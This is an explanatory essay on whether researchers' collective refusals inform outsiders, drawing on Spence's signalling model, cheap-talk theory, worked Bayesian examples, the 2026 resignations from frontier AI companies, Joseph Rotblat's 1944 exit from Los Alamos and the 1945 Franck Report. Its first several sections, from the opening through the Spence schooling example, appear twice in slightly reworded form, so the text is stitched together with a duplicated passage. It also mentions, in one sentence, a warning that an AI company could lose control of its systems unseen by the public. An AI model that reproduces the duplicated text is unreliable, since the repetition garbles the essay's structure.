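# Collective Refusal by AI Researchers as a Public Signal

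## How a refusal can inform outsiders even if it stops nothing

Scientists and engineers sometimes refuse to work on a technology, or to take money for it, because they think it is dangerous or wrong. In 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1985 and 1986 academics at American universities pledged to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile-defence research programme that the US government had announced in 1983 and critics called Star Wars. In 2026 researchers resigned, with public warnings, from frontier AI companies (firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI models). A refusal is collective when several people make or pledge it together.

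The usual objection to refusing is that somebody else will do the work. An employer who loses one physicist or AI researcher can generally hire another and finish the bomb or the model at about the same time. Whether that makes the refusal pointless depends on its purpose.

### Slowing a project and informing outsiders

A refusal can have a supply effect, slowing a project because skilled people withhold their labour. It can also have a signal effect, changing what outsiders believe or do because they saw the refusal. The supply effect depends directly on replaceability, meaning how easily an employer can fill the place of someone who refuses. If a company finds an equally good engineer within a month, the project loses one engineer-month of work.

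Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes safety researchers who feel caught because less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The opposing view is that skilled researchers are too scarce to replace easily. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, repeats an unnamed technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though it acknowledges that the number has grown. It puts the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. Both views can be right, because a handful of researchers could probably slow a project by leaving but most could not.

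A refusal can inform outsiders because insiders have seen test results, incidents and internal arguments that outsiders cannot check. Benton warns that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Outsiders can still watch how the people who have inspected the project behave. If a regulator draws a conclusion from a researcher's resignation, hiring a replacement does not undo what the regulator learned.

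A refusal can be easier to interpret when the researchers are replaceable. An irreplaceable researcher has bargaining power, so a threat to leave may be a bid for money or control. A junior researcher has little such leverage, so outsiders have one less reason to doubt the stated motive. But if the newcomers worry less than the people they replaced, the company will have fewer employees who would speak up next time.

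A refusal can inform outsiders only if they notice it. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) gave the standard names to two responses to decline in a firm, an organisation or a country: exit is leaving, and voice is speaking up to put things right. Exit without voice can leave outsiders guessing. James Mattis resigned as US defense secretary in late 2018 after deep disagreements with President Trump, but refrained from public criticism until June 2020, as Public Books' *Listen Closely* recounts. The Star Wars pledge, in contrast, combined exit with voice. According to *Interface with the Public*, a discussion of research ethics from the American Physical Society, physicists could have refused SDI money silently, but a key motive for signing was to communicate with Congress and the public. Hirschman noticed the same mixture in the American counterculture of the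 1960s, whose members left conventional society so conspicuously that their exit came close to voice.

He also saw that when an organisation's most valuable members leave, voice inside it weakens. Someone who resigns publicly informs outsiders once and gives up the chance to argue from within. Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, acknowledges this loss in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He urges staff to go, but grants that employees have far more information and resources than the public.

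### Why a price can carry information

Anyone can announce that a project is dangerous. *Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, uses employers and job applicants to show when an action can settle a question that an announcement cannot.

In Spence's model, an employer cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them, but can see how much schooling they have. Suppose that workers in one group produce 1 and workers in another produce 2, and that schooling changes neither figure. A quantity *y* of schooling costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anybody with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker who gets the schooling ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 without it. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than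 1. Only the more productive workers therefore get the schooling, and the employer is right to treat it as a sign of productivity. The same sorting happens at any threshold between 1 and 2. Below 1 everybody would get the schooling, and above 2 nobody would.

The work here is done by the difference between the two prices.

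## How a refusal can inform outsiders even if it stops nothing

Scientists and engineers sometimes refuse to work on a technology, or to take money for it, because they think it dangerous or wrong. In 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1985 and 1986 academics at American universities pledged to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a US missile-defence research programme announced in 1983 and nicknamed Star Wars by critics. In 2026 researchers resigned, with public warnings, from frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A refusal is collective when several people make it together or pledge it jointly.

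The usual objection to refusing is that somebody else will do the work. An employer who loses one researcher can generally hire another and finish the bomb or the model at about the same time. Whether that makes the refusal pointless depends on what the researcher hoped to achieve.

### Slowing a project and informing outsiders

A refusal can have a supply effect, slowing a project because skilled people withhold their labour, and a signal effect, changing what outsiders believe or do because they saw the refusal. The supply effect depends on replaceability, meaning how easily an employer can replace someone who refuses. If a company finds an equally good engineer within a month, the project loses one engineer-month of work.

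Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes safety researchers who feel caught between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stop and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they continue. The opposing view is that top researchers are too scarce to replace easily. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, repeats an unnamed technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though it concedes that the number has grown. It puts the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. Both views can be right, since a handful of researchers could probably slow a project by leaving, but most could not.

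Insiders have seen test results, incidents and internal arguments that outsiders cannot check. Benton warns that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Outsiders who cannot inspect a project can still learn from how insiders behave, and hiring a replacement does not undo what a regulator learned from a resignation.

A refusal can be easier for outsiders to interpret when the researchers are easy to replace. An irreplaceable researcher has bargaining power, so a threat to leave may be a bid for money or control. A junior researcher has little such leverage, so outsiders have one less reason to doubt the stated motive. But if the replacements worry less than the people who left, the company will have fewer employees who would speak up next time.

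A refusal can inform outsiders only if they notice it. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) gave the standard names to two responses to decline in a firm, organisation or country. Exit is leaving, and voice is speaking up to put things right. Exit without voice can leave outsiders unsure why someone left. James Mattis resigned as US defense secretary in late 2018 after deep disagreements with President Trump, and then, as Public Books' *Listen Closely* recounts, refrained from public criticism until June 2020. The Star Wars pledge, by contrast, was a public refusal of SDI money. According to *Interface with the Public*, the American Physical Society's discussion of research ethics, physicists could have refused the money silently, but a key motive for the petition was to communicate with Congress and the public. Hirschman noticed a similar mixture in the hippies,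 who left conventional society so conspicuously that their exit came close to voice.

Hirschman also observed that when an organisation's most valuable members leave, voice inside it weakens. Someone who resigns publicly therefore informs outsiders once and gives up the chance to argue from within. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, concedes part of this in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He urges staff to leave but grants that employees have far more information and resources than the public.

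### Why a price can carry information

Anyone can announce that a project is dangerous. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence used the example of employers and job applicants to show when an action can settle a question that an announcement cannot.

In Spence's model, an employer can see how much schooling applicants have but not how productive they are. Suppose that workers in one group produce 1, workers in another produce 2, and schooling changes neither figure. A quantity *y* of schooling costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anybody with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker who gets the schooling ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without it. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive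 workers therefore get the schooling, and the employer is right to treat it as a sign of productivity. The same sorting happens at any threshold between 1 and 2. Below 1 everybody would get the schooling, and above 2 nobody would.

Schooling can show an employer which workers are more productive only if it is a greater burden for the less productive ones. If the burden were the same for both groups, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however expensive the schooling. Likewise, the size of a researcher's sacrifice does not by itself prove sincerity. A researcher who resigns gives up the same salary and unvested shares whether or not they believe the project is dangerous. But staying is harder for someone who thinks the project may end in catastrophe, because each further month weighs on their conscience. Spence's model counts psychic costs as well as monetary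 ones, so it can include this burden. Leaving is therefore easier, on balance, for worried researchers than for unworried ones, so a resignation can help outsiders tell them apart. A costly signal in this sense is an act that informs because people without the belief it expresses would rarely make the sacrifice it requires.

In Spence's model, an employer hires repeatedly, sees how productive the workers turn out to be, and corrects any wrong idea about what schooling means. This learning process works poorly for resignations on principle, because outsiders see few of them and seldom find out whether the risk was as high as the resigner believed. They therefore largely have to guess what a resignation means.

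The opposite case is cheap talk, a statement that the speaker gives up little or nothing to make, whether or not it is true. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range, where speakers can lie freely about things nobody can check. At the other end, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, as when someone publishes authentic documents. A refusal falls between the two, since a person can resign insincerely but still loses the job.

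Cheap talk can convey information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender whose message leads a receiver to make a decision that affects them both. They found that the sender reports only a rough range in which the truth lies, and that talk generally informs more when the two sides want more similar things. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk can reveal everything when interests are fully shared, but reveals nothing useful when they are directly opposed.

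A simple example shows how the roughness arises. Suppose that a project's danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a regulator wants the strictness of the rules to match it. A researcher knows the danger and always wants rules 0.1 stricter than the regulator would choose. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the rules and its own ideal. Exact reports break down because a researcher who sees 0.5 would report 0.6, and the regulator, expecting this, would adjust the report downward. Talk alone can convey at most one of two messages, "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", to which the regulator responds with strictness 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the researcher wants 0.4, which is midway between the two responses, so lying gains nothing. If the researcher wanted rules stricter by 0.25 or more, talk alone would convey nothing.

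Many regulators probably see safety researchers as informed people who lean towards caution. They can take a warning that required no sacrifice as a crude sign that something is wrong, but they learn little more from it. Susanne Lohmann (1997) raises the same doubt about survey answers in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, a review of a book about the 1989 protests in Leipzig. Respondents are not rewarded for answering accurately, and their answers shift with the wording and order of the questions, so she prefers to draw inferences from actions that require some sacrifice.

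### One resignation, one signature

In a hypothetical example, an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a project is high-risk. A given insider has a 5% chance of resigning publicly over the risk if it is high, and a 1% chance if it is low. Among 1,000 such projects, 200 would be high-risk, and the insider would resign in 10 of them. The other 800 would be low-risk, and the insider would resign in 8. Since 10 of the 18 resignations come from high-risk projects, an outsider who sees a resignation should raise their estimate from 20% to about 56%.

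Now suppose that the same insider can sign an open letter without giving anything up, and that insiders sign with probability 50% if the risk is high and 35% if it is low. The letter gets 100 signatures from the high-risk projects and 280 from the low-risk ones, so an outsider who sees an insider sign puts the probability that the risk is high at about 26% (100 in 380).

| What the outsider sees | Probability if the risk is high | Probability if the risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Outsider's belief afterwards |
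|---|---|---|---|---|
| One insider resigns publicly | 5% | 1% | 5 | 56% |
| One insider signs a free letter | 50% | 35% | 1.4 | 26% |
| One insider does not resign | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | 19% |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. It measures the strength of the evidence a refusal provides, separately from what an outsider believed beforehand. Someone who began at 2% would reach only about 9% after seeing the same resignation. This partly explains why one resignation can alarm people who already half-suspected a danger and leave everyone else unmoved.

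Additional resignations tell an outsider less when the insiders relied on the same evidence, as people on the same project often do. Suppose an outsider puts the chance that the risk is high at 20%, and a resignation is five times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low. One resignation raises the outsider's estimate to 56%. Ten independent resignations would give a combined ratio of almost ten million and make the outsider practically certain. But suppose all ten insiders formed their view from one internal safety test, which gives an alarming result 90% of the time when the risk is high and 15% of the time when it is low. Seeing an alarming result directly would raise the outsider's estimate to 60%, so resignations based on that test alone cannot raise it further, however many people resign. The nine resignations after the first add at most four points. Two resignations based on unrelated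 evidence would raise the estimate to about 86%.

### What the people who stay imply

In the last row of the table, one employee who stays changes the outsider's estimate by less than a point, but the effect adds up across a large staff. At a company with 1,000 employees, the rates above imply about 50 public resignations if the risk is high and about 10 if it is low. If exactly 10 people resign, newspapers will report ten alarmed insiders, but an outsider should expect that many from a low-risk project. The 990 who stay are evidence against high risk, and they outweigh the ten who resign. If each employee's choice counts as separate evidence, the break-even point is about 25 resignations, and fewer than that should lower the outsider's estimate of the risk.

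Multiplying the evidence from each person's choice again gives too extreme a result, odds of about 220 billion to one against high risk. The people who stayed read the same internal test as those who left. If everyone based their choice on that one test, the outsider's estimate of the probability of high risk can fall no lower than about 3%, the same as for someone who had read a reassuring result.

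The figure of 50 is the harder problem because it rests on the assumption that worried people leave, and there is considerable testimony that many stay. Benton says that many former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, on the fatalism of those who remained, who took the race as given and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a joint walk-out, adds more ordinary reasons for staying, including lost income and work visas that depend on the job. It also warns that the public may be wrongly reassured by the researchers who carry on.

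Lohmann's review contains a small model of this problem. Ten people would all gain equally from a change, and three of them must act to bring it about. Each has a private cost of acting, drawn at random between zero and the full value of the change. Three patterns of behaviour can sustain themselves: nobody acts, each person acts with a probability of about 3.6%, or each acts with a probability of about 28%. The people and their wishes are the same in all three, but they expect different numbers of others to act. Everyone may therefore want the change even when nobody protests or refuses to work.

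If such reasons hold back most worried staff, the expected number of resignations under high risk might be 12 rather than 50. Ten resignations would then barely change the outsider's estimate, from 20% to about 17%. Staff can also remove the ambiguity by speaking out while they stay. After Coxon's resignation, Fortune (2026) reported, people still working at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, so their staying no longer implied that they thought the risk was low.

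### What weakens the signal

Researchers usually have mixed motives for resigning, and outsiders cannot see them. A researcher may leave partly because of a better job, a quarrel with a manager or a book contract, and truthfully mention the risk as well. Suppose that such departures add two percentage points to the resignation rate whatever the risk is, so that the rates become 7% and 3%. The same resignation then raises the outsider's estimate to 37% instead of 56%.

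A refuser's sacrifice informs outsiders only if they can see it. Few people know how much unvested stock a resigner forfeited or whether a new employer had already made an offer. Outsiders can also assume a sacrifice where there is none. The APS discussion gives the example of a beginning graduate student, paid from an adviser's National Science Foundation grant, who pledges never to seek SDI money but had no plans to seek any. The discussion raises the question of whether the signature misleads. Congress would have counted it like any other. In his book, Hirschman treated voice as a burden and exit as generally free of one, except where loyalty holds people back. He later wrote that the protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings, had made him reconsider voice. People can find protest rewarding in itself, and when they do, outsiders should not count it as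 a sacrifice. Experimenters have also tested whether audiences give experts any credit for personal sacrifice.

The people most likely to resign over a risk are those who feared it most before they saw the project from the inside. A resignation by someone who had a 30% chance of resigning if the risk were high and a 25% chance if it were low raises an outsider's estimate that the risk is high only from 20% to 23%. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) models protest with this problem. Some extremists act regardless of their private information, to influence the political leader. Some moderates stay at home because they barely care which policy wins. Only moderates who care enough to act, and who act because of what they know, supply information. A rational leader discounts the turnout for extremists and shifts policy if the remaining number passes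 a threshold. By the same reasoning, a resignation by somebody who had long defended the company should count for more than one by its best-known internal critic.

A message can also be too vague to act on. An outsider who concludes that there is a 56% chance the risk is high still does not know which system is dangerous, how soon, or what rule would help. Benton's letter is easier to act on than most because it makes specific demands: more disclosure about how fast capabilities are improving, stricter reporting of incidents and near-misses, and safety frameworks that meet minimum standards and are independently assessed. The APS discussion draws a related distinction between a professional judgement on a technical question and the political sentiment of a group who happen to be professionals. According to the discussion, physicists keep the public's trust partly by making clear which of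 these they are offering.

### Refusing together

Ten people who refuse together show that the worry is not one person's quirk or grievance. If they come from different teams, or better still different companies, their evidence overlaps less, and outsiders can treat them more like separate witnesses. Coordination also helps people who were waiting for others to move, as in Lohmann's small model.

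But outsiders may wonder whether people joined an organised refusal out of conviction or because friends asked them. Joining is also safer in a crowd, since an employer finds it harder to punish a hundred people than one. Both effects raise the number of refusals that would occur even if the risk from the AI work were low, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. A list of names is more informative when outsiders know how many people the organisers approached, because ten refusals out of twelve show much wider agreement than ten out of a thousand.

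The walk-out proposal shows how hard it is to make a pledge both safe to sign and informative to outsiders. Researchers would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for a fixed number of months if enough employees at every frontier company promised the same. Until then, a website would publish only the tallies, under disguised company names. The proposal argues that such a pledge would be a stronger statement than an open letter because signatories declare themselves willing to make a real sacrifice. That is true only to the extent that they expect to make it. If they think there is a one in a hundred chance that every company reaches the threshold, their expected sacrifice is about a hundredth of what a certain walk-out would involve, and the pledge is much closer to a signature that risks nothing than to a resignation. The secrecy that makes signing safe also weakens the signal, because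 outsiders cannot judge who signed or what those people knew. A lower threshold would make a walk-out more likely, so the pledge would mean more but fewer people would dare to sign it.

### Four questions for any refusal

The reasoning above turns into four questions to put to each historical case.

1. Who saw it? A refusal that stayed secret, or reached only the refuser's superiors, could not inform the public at the time, whatever historians make of it now.
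2. What did it cost? The answer has to include what the refuser would have paid for staying, and how much of the price was visible from outside.
3. What did it reveal? This depends on what outsiders already believed, on whether the refusers had private information or shared a single source, and on how many of their colleagues carried on.
4. What changed afterwards? A law or a cancelled programme that follows a refusal may have had other causes, so the useful comparison is with what would probably have happened without it.

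## Joseph Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project, 1944

Joseph Rotblat is the usual example of a scientist who left the atomic bomb project on principle, though hardly anyone knew at the time that principle was involved. He left Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, in December 1944 and did not publish the full story until August 1985.

Rotblat was a Polish nuclear physicist who came to Liverpool in April 1939 to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. That August he went back to Warsaw to fetch his wife, Tola. His biographer Andrew Brown writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025) that she was recovering from appendicitis and her doctors thought her unfit to travel. Rotblat returned alone, and within days Germany invaded Poland.

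Rotblat had already worked out that a fission bomb might be possible, and he had doubts about working on one. Martin Underwood (2008), in *The Conscience of this Nuclear Age*, writes that Rotblat settled these doubts by reasoning that if Hitler had a bomb, the only way to stop him from using it was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. That argument justified the work only while a German bomb was a real prospect.

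### What he learned at Los Alamos

Historians rely heavily on two accounts by Rotblat. One is his 1985 article *Leaving the bomb project*, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History excerpts as *Rotblat Account*. The other is a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin, which the museum publishes as *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*.

Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944 and joined the physicists working with the cyclotron, a particle accelerator. His main job was an experiment to count the gamma rays that accompany fission. He also saw more than most of his colleagues did. He attended the coordinating council, where the heads of sections met, and his office was next to that of Edward Teller, who was already working on the hydrogen bomb. Chadwick, who led the British team, passed intelligence on to him and once asked him to work out whether the Germans could poison London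 with shells full of radioactive material. (Rotblat concluded that they could not make enough of it.)

In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was staying. According to Rotblat, Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, talked to Rotblat in the mornings about the nuclear arms race he expected after the war. Rotblat was unhappy but stayed, because he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut to the bomb.

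In October, Chadwick visited from Washington and told Rotblat that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. The news convinced Rotblat to leave, and he said so a few days later. Chadwick objected that this would cause a great deal of trouble with the Americans, but he took the request to Peer de Silva, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos.

### The spy file and the cover story

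De Silva showed Chadwick a thick file on Rotblat. According to the file, Rotblat had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland, and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Underwood mentions that Rotblat had learned to fly while in America, which would have made the allegation look more plausible.

Brian Cathcart's obituary in The Independent, *Sir Joseph Rotblat* (2005), traces the suspicion of Rotblat to a young Englishwoman who was in Santa Fe for treatment for a hearing problem. Rotblat had befriended her and had probably been more open about his work than he should have been. She talked about him to a friend, who convinced herself and the security agents that he was up to no good. Chadwick had allowed Rotblat's visits to the Englishwoman, but they still broke a security rule. The agents' reports gave dates and places, and Rotblat could show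 that he had been elsewhere. De Silva conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving.

Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was leaving because he was worried about Tola, from whom he had heard nothing for years. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

There is little sign that losing Rotblat's labor slowed the project. Cathcart writes that Rotblat made no significant contribution to the bomb and at times complained of having nothing to do. Los Alamos tested its first bomb in July 1945, less than seven months after he sailed for Britain.

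The departure also failed as a signal. Security officials were among the few who knew he had asked to leave, and they treated the request as evidence about him rather than about the bomb. A foreign citizen might ask to leave a secret weapons project early because of his conscience, or because he was a spy who had gathered enough material. His colleagues heard that he was leaving because of his wife. A physicist might go home to look for his wife whether or not the project was still justified, so his departure gave them no reason to reconsider their own work.

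The other scientists would have learned far more from Rotblat's reason for leaving than from his departure. He left because of news about the German programme. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, writes in a comment on Alex Wellerstein's *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (2012) that Groves tried to limit the spread of this news so that the scientists would keep working. De Silva's condition kept it from the people most likely to act on it, and the public did not yet know that the project existed.

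### How the 1985 account stands up

Rotblat published his four-page account of the episode in August 1985, forty years after Hiroshima. He told Sherwin that for a long time he had not wanted to talk about it, and that he wrote the article because the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* asked him to. One of them, John Holdren, agreed to do Rotblat a favour only if he wrote it. Sherwin, who had written a book on the Manhattan Project, was embarrassed in 1989 to find how much of Rotblat's part in the project he had missed.

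In the version that reached the public, Rotblat learned that the Germans had no bomb, and he left. He warned that this account was incomplete. Wellerstein, reporting a talk by Brown, quotes Rotblat's caveat that he had left out "all extraneous personal elements" but did not mean that they were unimportant. The largest of these was his family. Tola's last letter dated from December 1939, and his mother and siblings were in Poland too. Cathcart thinks Rotblat strongly wanted to go and look for them, so the cover story was partly true.

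Brown has also argued that Rotblat's superiors pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Groves had made an exception for him but did not want people carrying bomb secrets around the world after the war. The problem grew more serious when French scientists working on the project in Canada wanted to go home and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. Chadwick could make his own position easier by removing anybody who was not British from his team. Brown also cites a letter in which Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics in having Rotblat back in Liverpool, where nobody else knew as much about cyclotrons.

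Wellerstein notes that the row over the French surfaced in December 1944. If Rotblat asked to leave in October or soon after, the row can explain why Chadwick and Groves let him go but not why he asked. However, the October date comes from Rotblat's memory 45 years later. Sherwin questioned it because the Allied mission searching Europe for German nuclear research had not found its direct evidence by then. Rotblat was sure of the month, but he was equally sure that he had arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944. According to Groves's appointment book, he was in the general's Washington office on 25 February, still on his way there.

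Other details of Rotblat's account are in doubt. He wrote that a box containing all his documents vanished from the train between Washington and New York as he was leaving, but a large number of his personal papers from Los Alamos are now in an archive in Cambridge. Underwood (2013), in *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive*, concludes that papers there are inconsistent with parts of his account. Rotblat's description of the dinner with Groves also changed. In 1985 he said Groves had described defeating the Soviets as the real purpose of the bomb, and in 1989 as one of its purposes. The gist is plausible, since Groves testified in 1954 that he had never had "any illusion on my part but that Russia was our enemy." But Rotblat kept working for months after that dinner, and the news about Germany better explains why he left.

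None of this shows that Rotblat invented his principled reason for leaving afterward. German troops still held Warsaw in December 1944, so going to Britain did not reunite him with his wife, Tola, and the reason he gave follows from his original argument for joining. But even if he had been free to announce that reason, his colleagues would have known that his wife was missing in Poland and that a superior could use him in Liverpool, and they could fairly have wondered whether he would have left anyway.

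Rotblat stayed in nuclear physics after he left the Manhattan Project. Chadwick wanted him to help collate the data that British scientists were bringing home from it. According to Brown, Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would join the British atomic programme. He did not move to medical physics, at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, until around 1950.

### Forty years of later work

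Rotblat became a public figure through his knowledge of bombs. In 1954 an American hydrogen-bomb test at Bikini Atoll showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. A Japanese scientist gave Rotblat an analysis of the dust, and from it he worked out that most of the explosive energy came from fission, which meant far more fallout than the Americans had admitted. Because he used no inside knowledge, other physicists could check his reasoning, and nobody had to judge his sincerity, as they would have had to with a resignation.

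Rotblat had met the philosopher Bertrand Russell that year on a BBC programme about the test. Russell then drafted a warning about thermonuclear war, which Albert Einstein signed shortly before he died. On 9 July 1955 Russell presented the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, with eleven signatories, to a packed hall in London. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) explains that Russell asked him to chair the press conference because reporters might ask technical questions about the hydrogen bomb, and he was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project. That work would have qualified him for the role even if he had not left the project.

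The manifesto called for a conference of scientists, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton offered to pay for one in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. In July 1957 twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union, met there. The Pugwash conferences that followed were mostly private so that people could speak freely, which makes their influence hard to trace. Underwood credits Rotblat with the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and with two arms treaties of 1972, while Cathcart thinks the influence is real but hard to measure. He points to firmer cases, such as the first link between Henry Kissinger and the North Vietnamese, which Pugwash provided in 1967.

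Eugene Rabinowitch did similar work without having resigned from the Manhattan Project. While there, he was the main writer of a 1945 report against using the bomb on civilians. He edited the *Bulletin* from its founding until 1973, planned the agenda of the first Pugwash conference with Rotblat and sat with him on the committee that organised the next ones. Rotblat, too, traced his campaigning to the work on the bomb and to what he had learned at Los Alamos. According to Brown, he resolved after Hiroshima to campaign against nuclear weapons and to leave academic nuclear physics.

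If anything, the way Rotblat left made his later work harder. Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Joseph Rotblat* attributes his exclusion from the United States until 1964 to the spying accusation. The exclusion was a serious handicap for someone trying to organise American scientists, and because he had kept his reasons for leaving to himself, the public could not have seen it as a sign of conviction.

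In 1995 Rotblat and the Pugwash conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Rotblat in *Science*, quotes the citation, "for efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms". Before the prize, Cathcart writes, the British public had barely heard of him. So most people who know about the resignation learned of it because of his later career. The resignation may have inspired scientists who read about it after 1985, but little of what Rotblat achieved before then can be credited to it.

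### Whether he was the only one

Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the bomb project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed. Cathcart writes that he was one of only two who quit Los Alamos in this way, but doesn't name the other. The evidence supports little more than calling him the only one known to have done so. De Silva made Rotblat keep his real reason quiet, and Chadwick suggested that he cite family reasons instead. Anyone else who left on similar terms would appear in the files to have left for family reasons too.

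Most scientists stayed, and Rotblat asked many of them why, in some cases long afterwards. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany was no longer in the race to build a bomb, but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most of the rest had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He had left the project himself, however, and the scientists he judged did not get to respond.

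The public could learn nothing from the silence of the scientists who stayed, because it did not know about them. Inside the laboratory their silence probably looked like agreement, though some of them had doubts. Many also did not know in late 1944, as Rotblat did, that Germany had abandoned its bomb program, so their staying did not show whether they supported building the bomb without a German rival. That excuse no longer held after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Almost everyone kept working, but within weeks some of the project's scientists in Chicago wrote to the government with their objections.

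## The Franck Report and the Szilard petition, 1945

The Chicago objectors worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab), the University of Chicago arm of the Manhattan Project. Unlike Rotblat, who had left in silence, they stayed and argued. They sent the government a report in June 1945 and a petition in July, both opposing a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They did not threaten to resign, and secrecy rules kept them from telling the public anything.

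The Chicago scientists had time to argue because their part of the bomb was nearly finished. In Freed and Groves (1963), the transcript of a filmed interview, Groves explains that they had done the science behind the plutonium plant at Hanford and that he kept them on hand in case of technical trouble. That left them free for what he called "academic discussions". Younger staff had been holding such discussions since 1944. According to *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002), the army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, so they booked a small room with a large anteroom, where they talked while waiting their turn.

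### The report of June 1945

Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up the Interim Committee, a mostly civilian body, to advise on atomic energy. On 2 June Arthur Compton, the Met Lab's director, briefed his staff on its work. A committee led by James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and refugee from Germany, wrote a reply by 11 June. Its other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. Rabinowitch drafted the text and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

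*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began by describing the committee as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". It first argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly on nuclear weapons, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union was so large that it must have uranium worth mining. Greater industrial strength would give the United States more and better bombs, but it would not make the country safe. A rival that feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and American industry and population were crowded into a few cities. Without an international agreement, the only protection the committee could see was to scatter both across the country.

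The Franck Report predicted that the nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. It said other nations might need three or four years to make up the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The committee therefore recommended that, if international control was achievable, the United States should first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It could still use the weapon on Japan later if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. If control was not achievable, the committee thought even a demonstration was probably a mistake, because it would start the arms race early. The United States would do better to say nothing for several years and build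 up a large stockpile. The committee thus opposed a surprise attack whether the prospects for diplomacy were good or bad, and it said that its case did not depend on humanitarian considerations.

The Franck Report was weakest on Japan itself. The committee doubted that the first bombs would break Japanese resistance, since ordinary bombing had already burned the main cities, but it gave no reason to think that an explosion on an empty island would do better. It was trying to shape the world after the war, while the officials who received the report were trying to end the war.

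### From Chicago to the Interim Committee

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says Compton attached a cover note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would save and the warning its use would give the world about any future war. Byers thinks Compton meant to weaken the report, and points out that the committee had considered both matters. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, reads the note more kindly, as raising doubts while urging Stimson to study the report.

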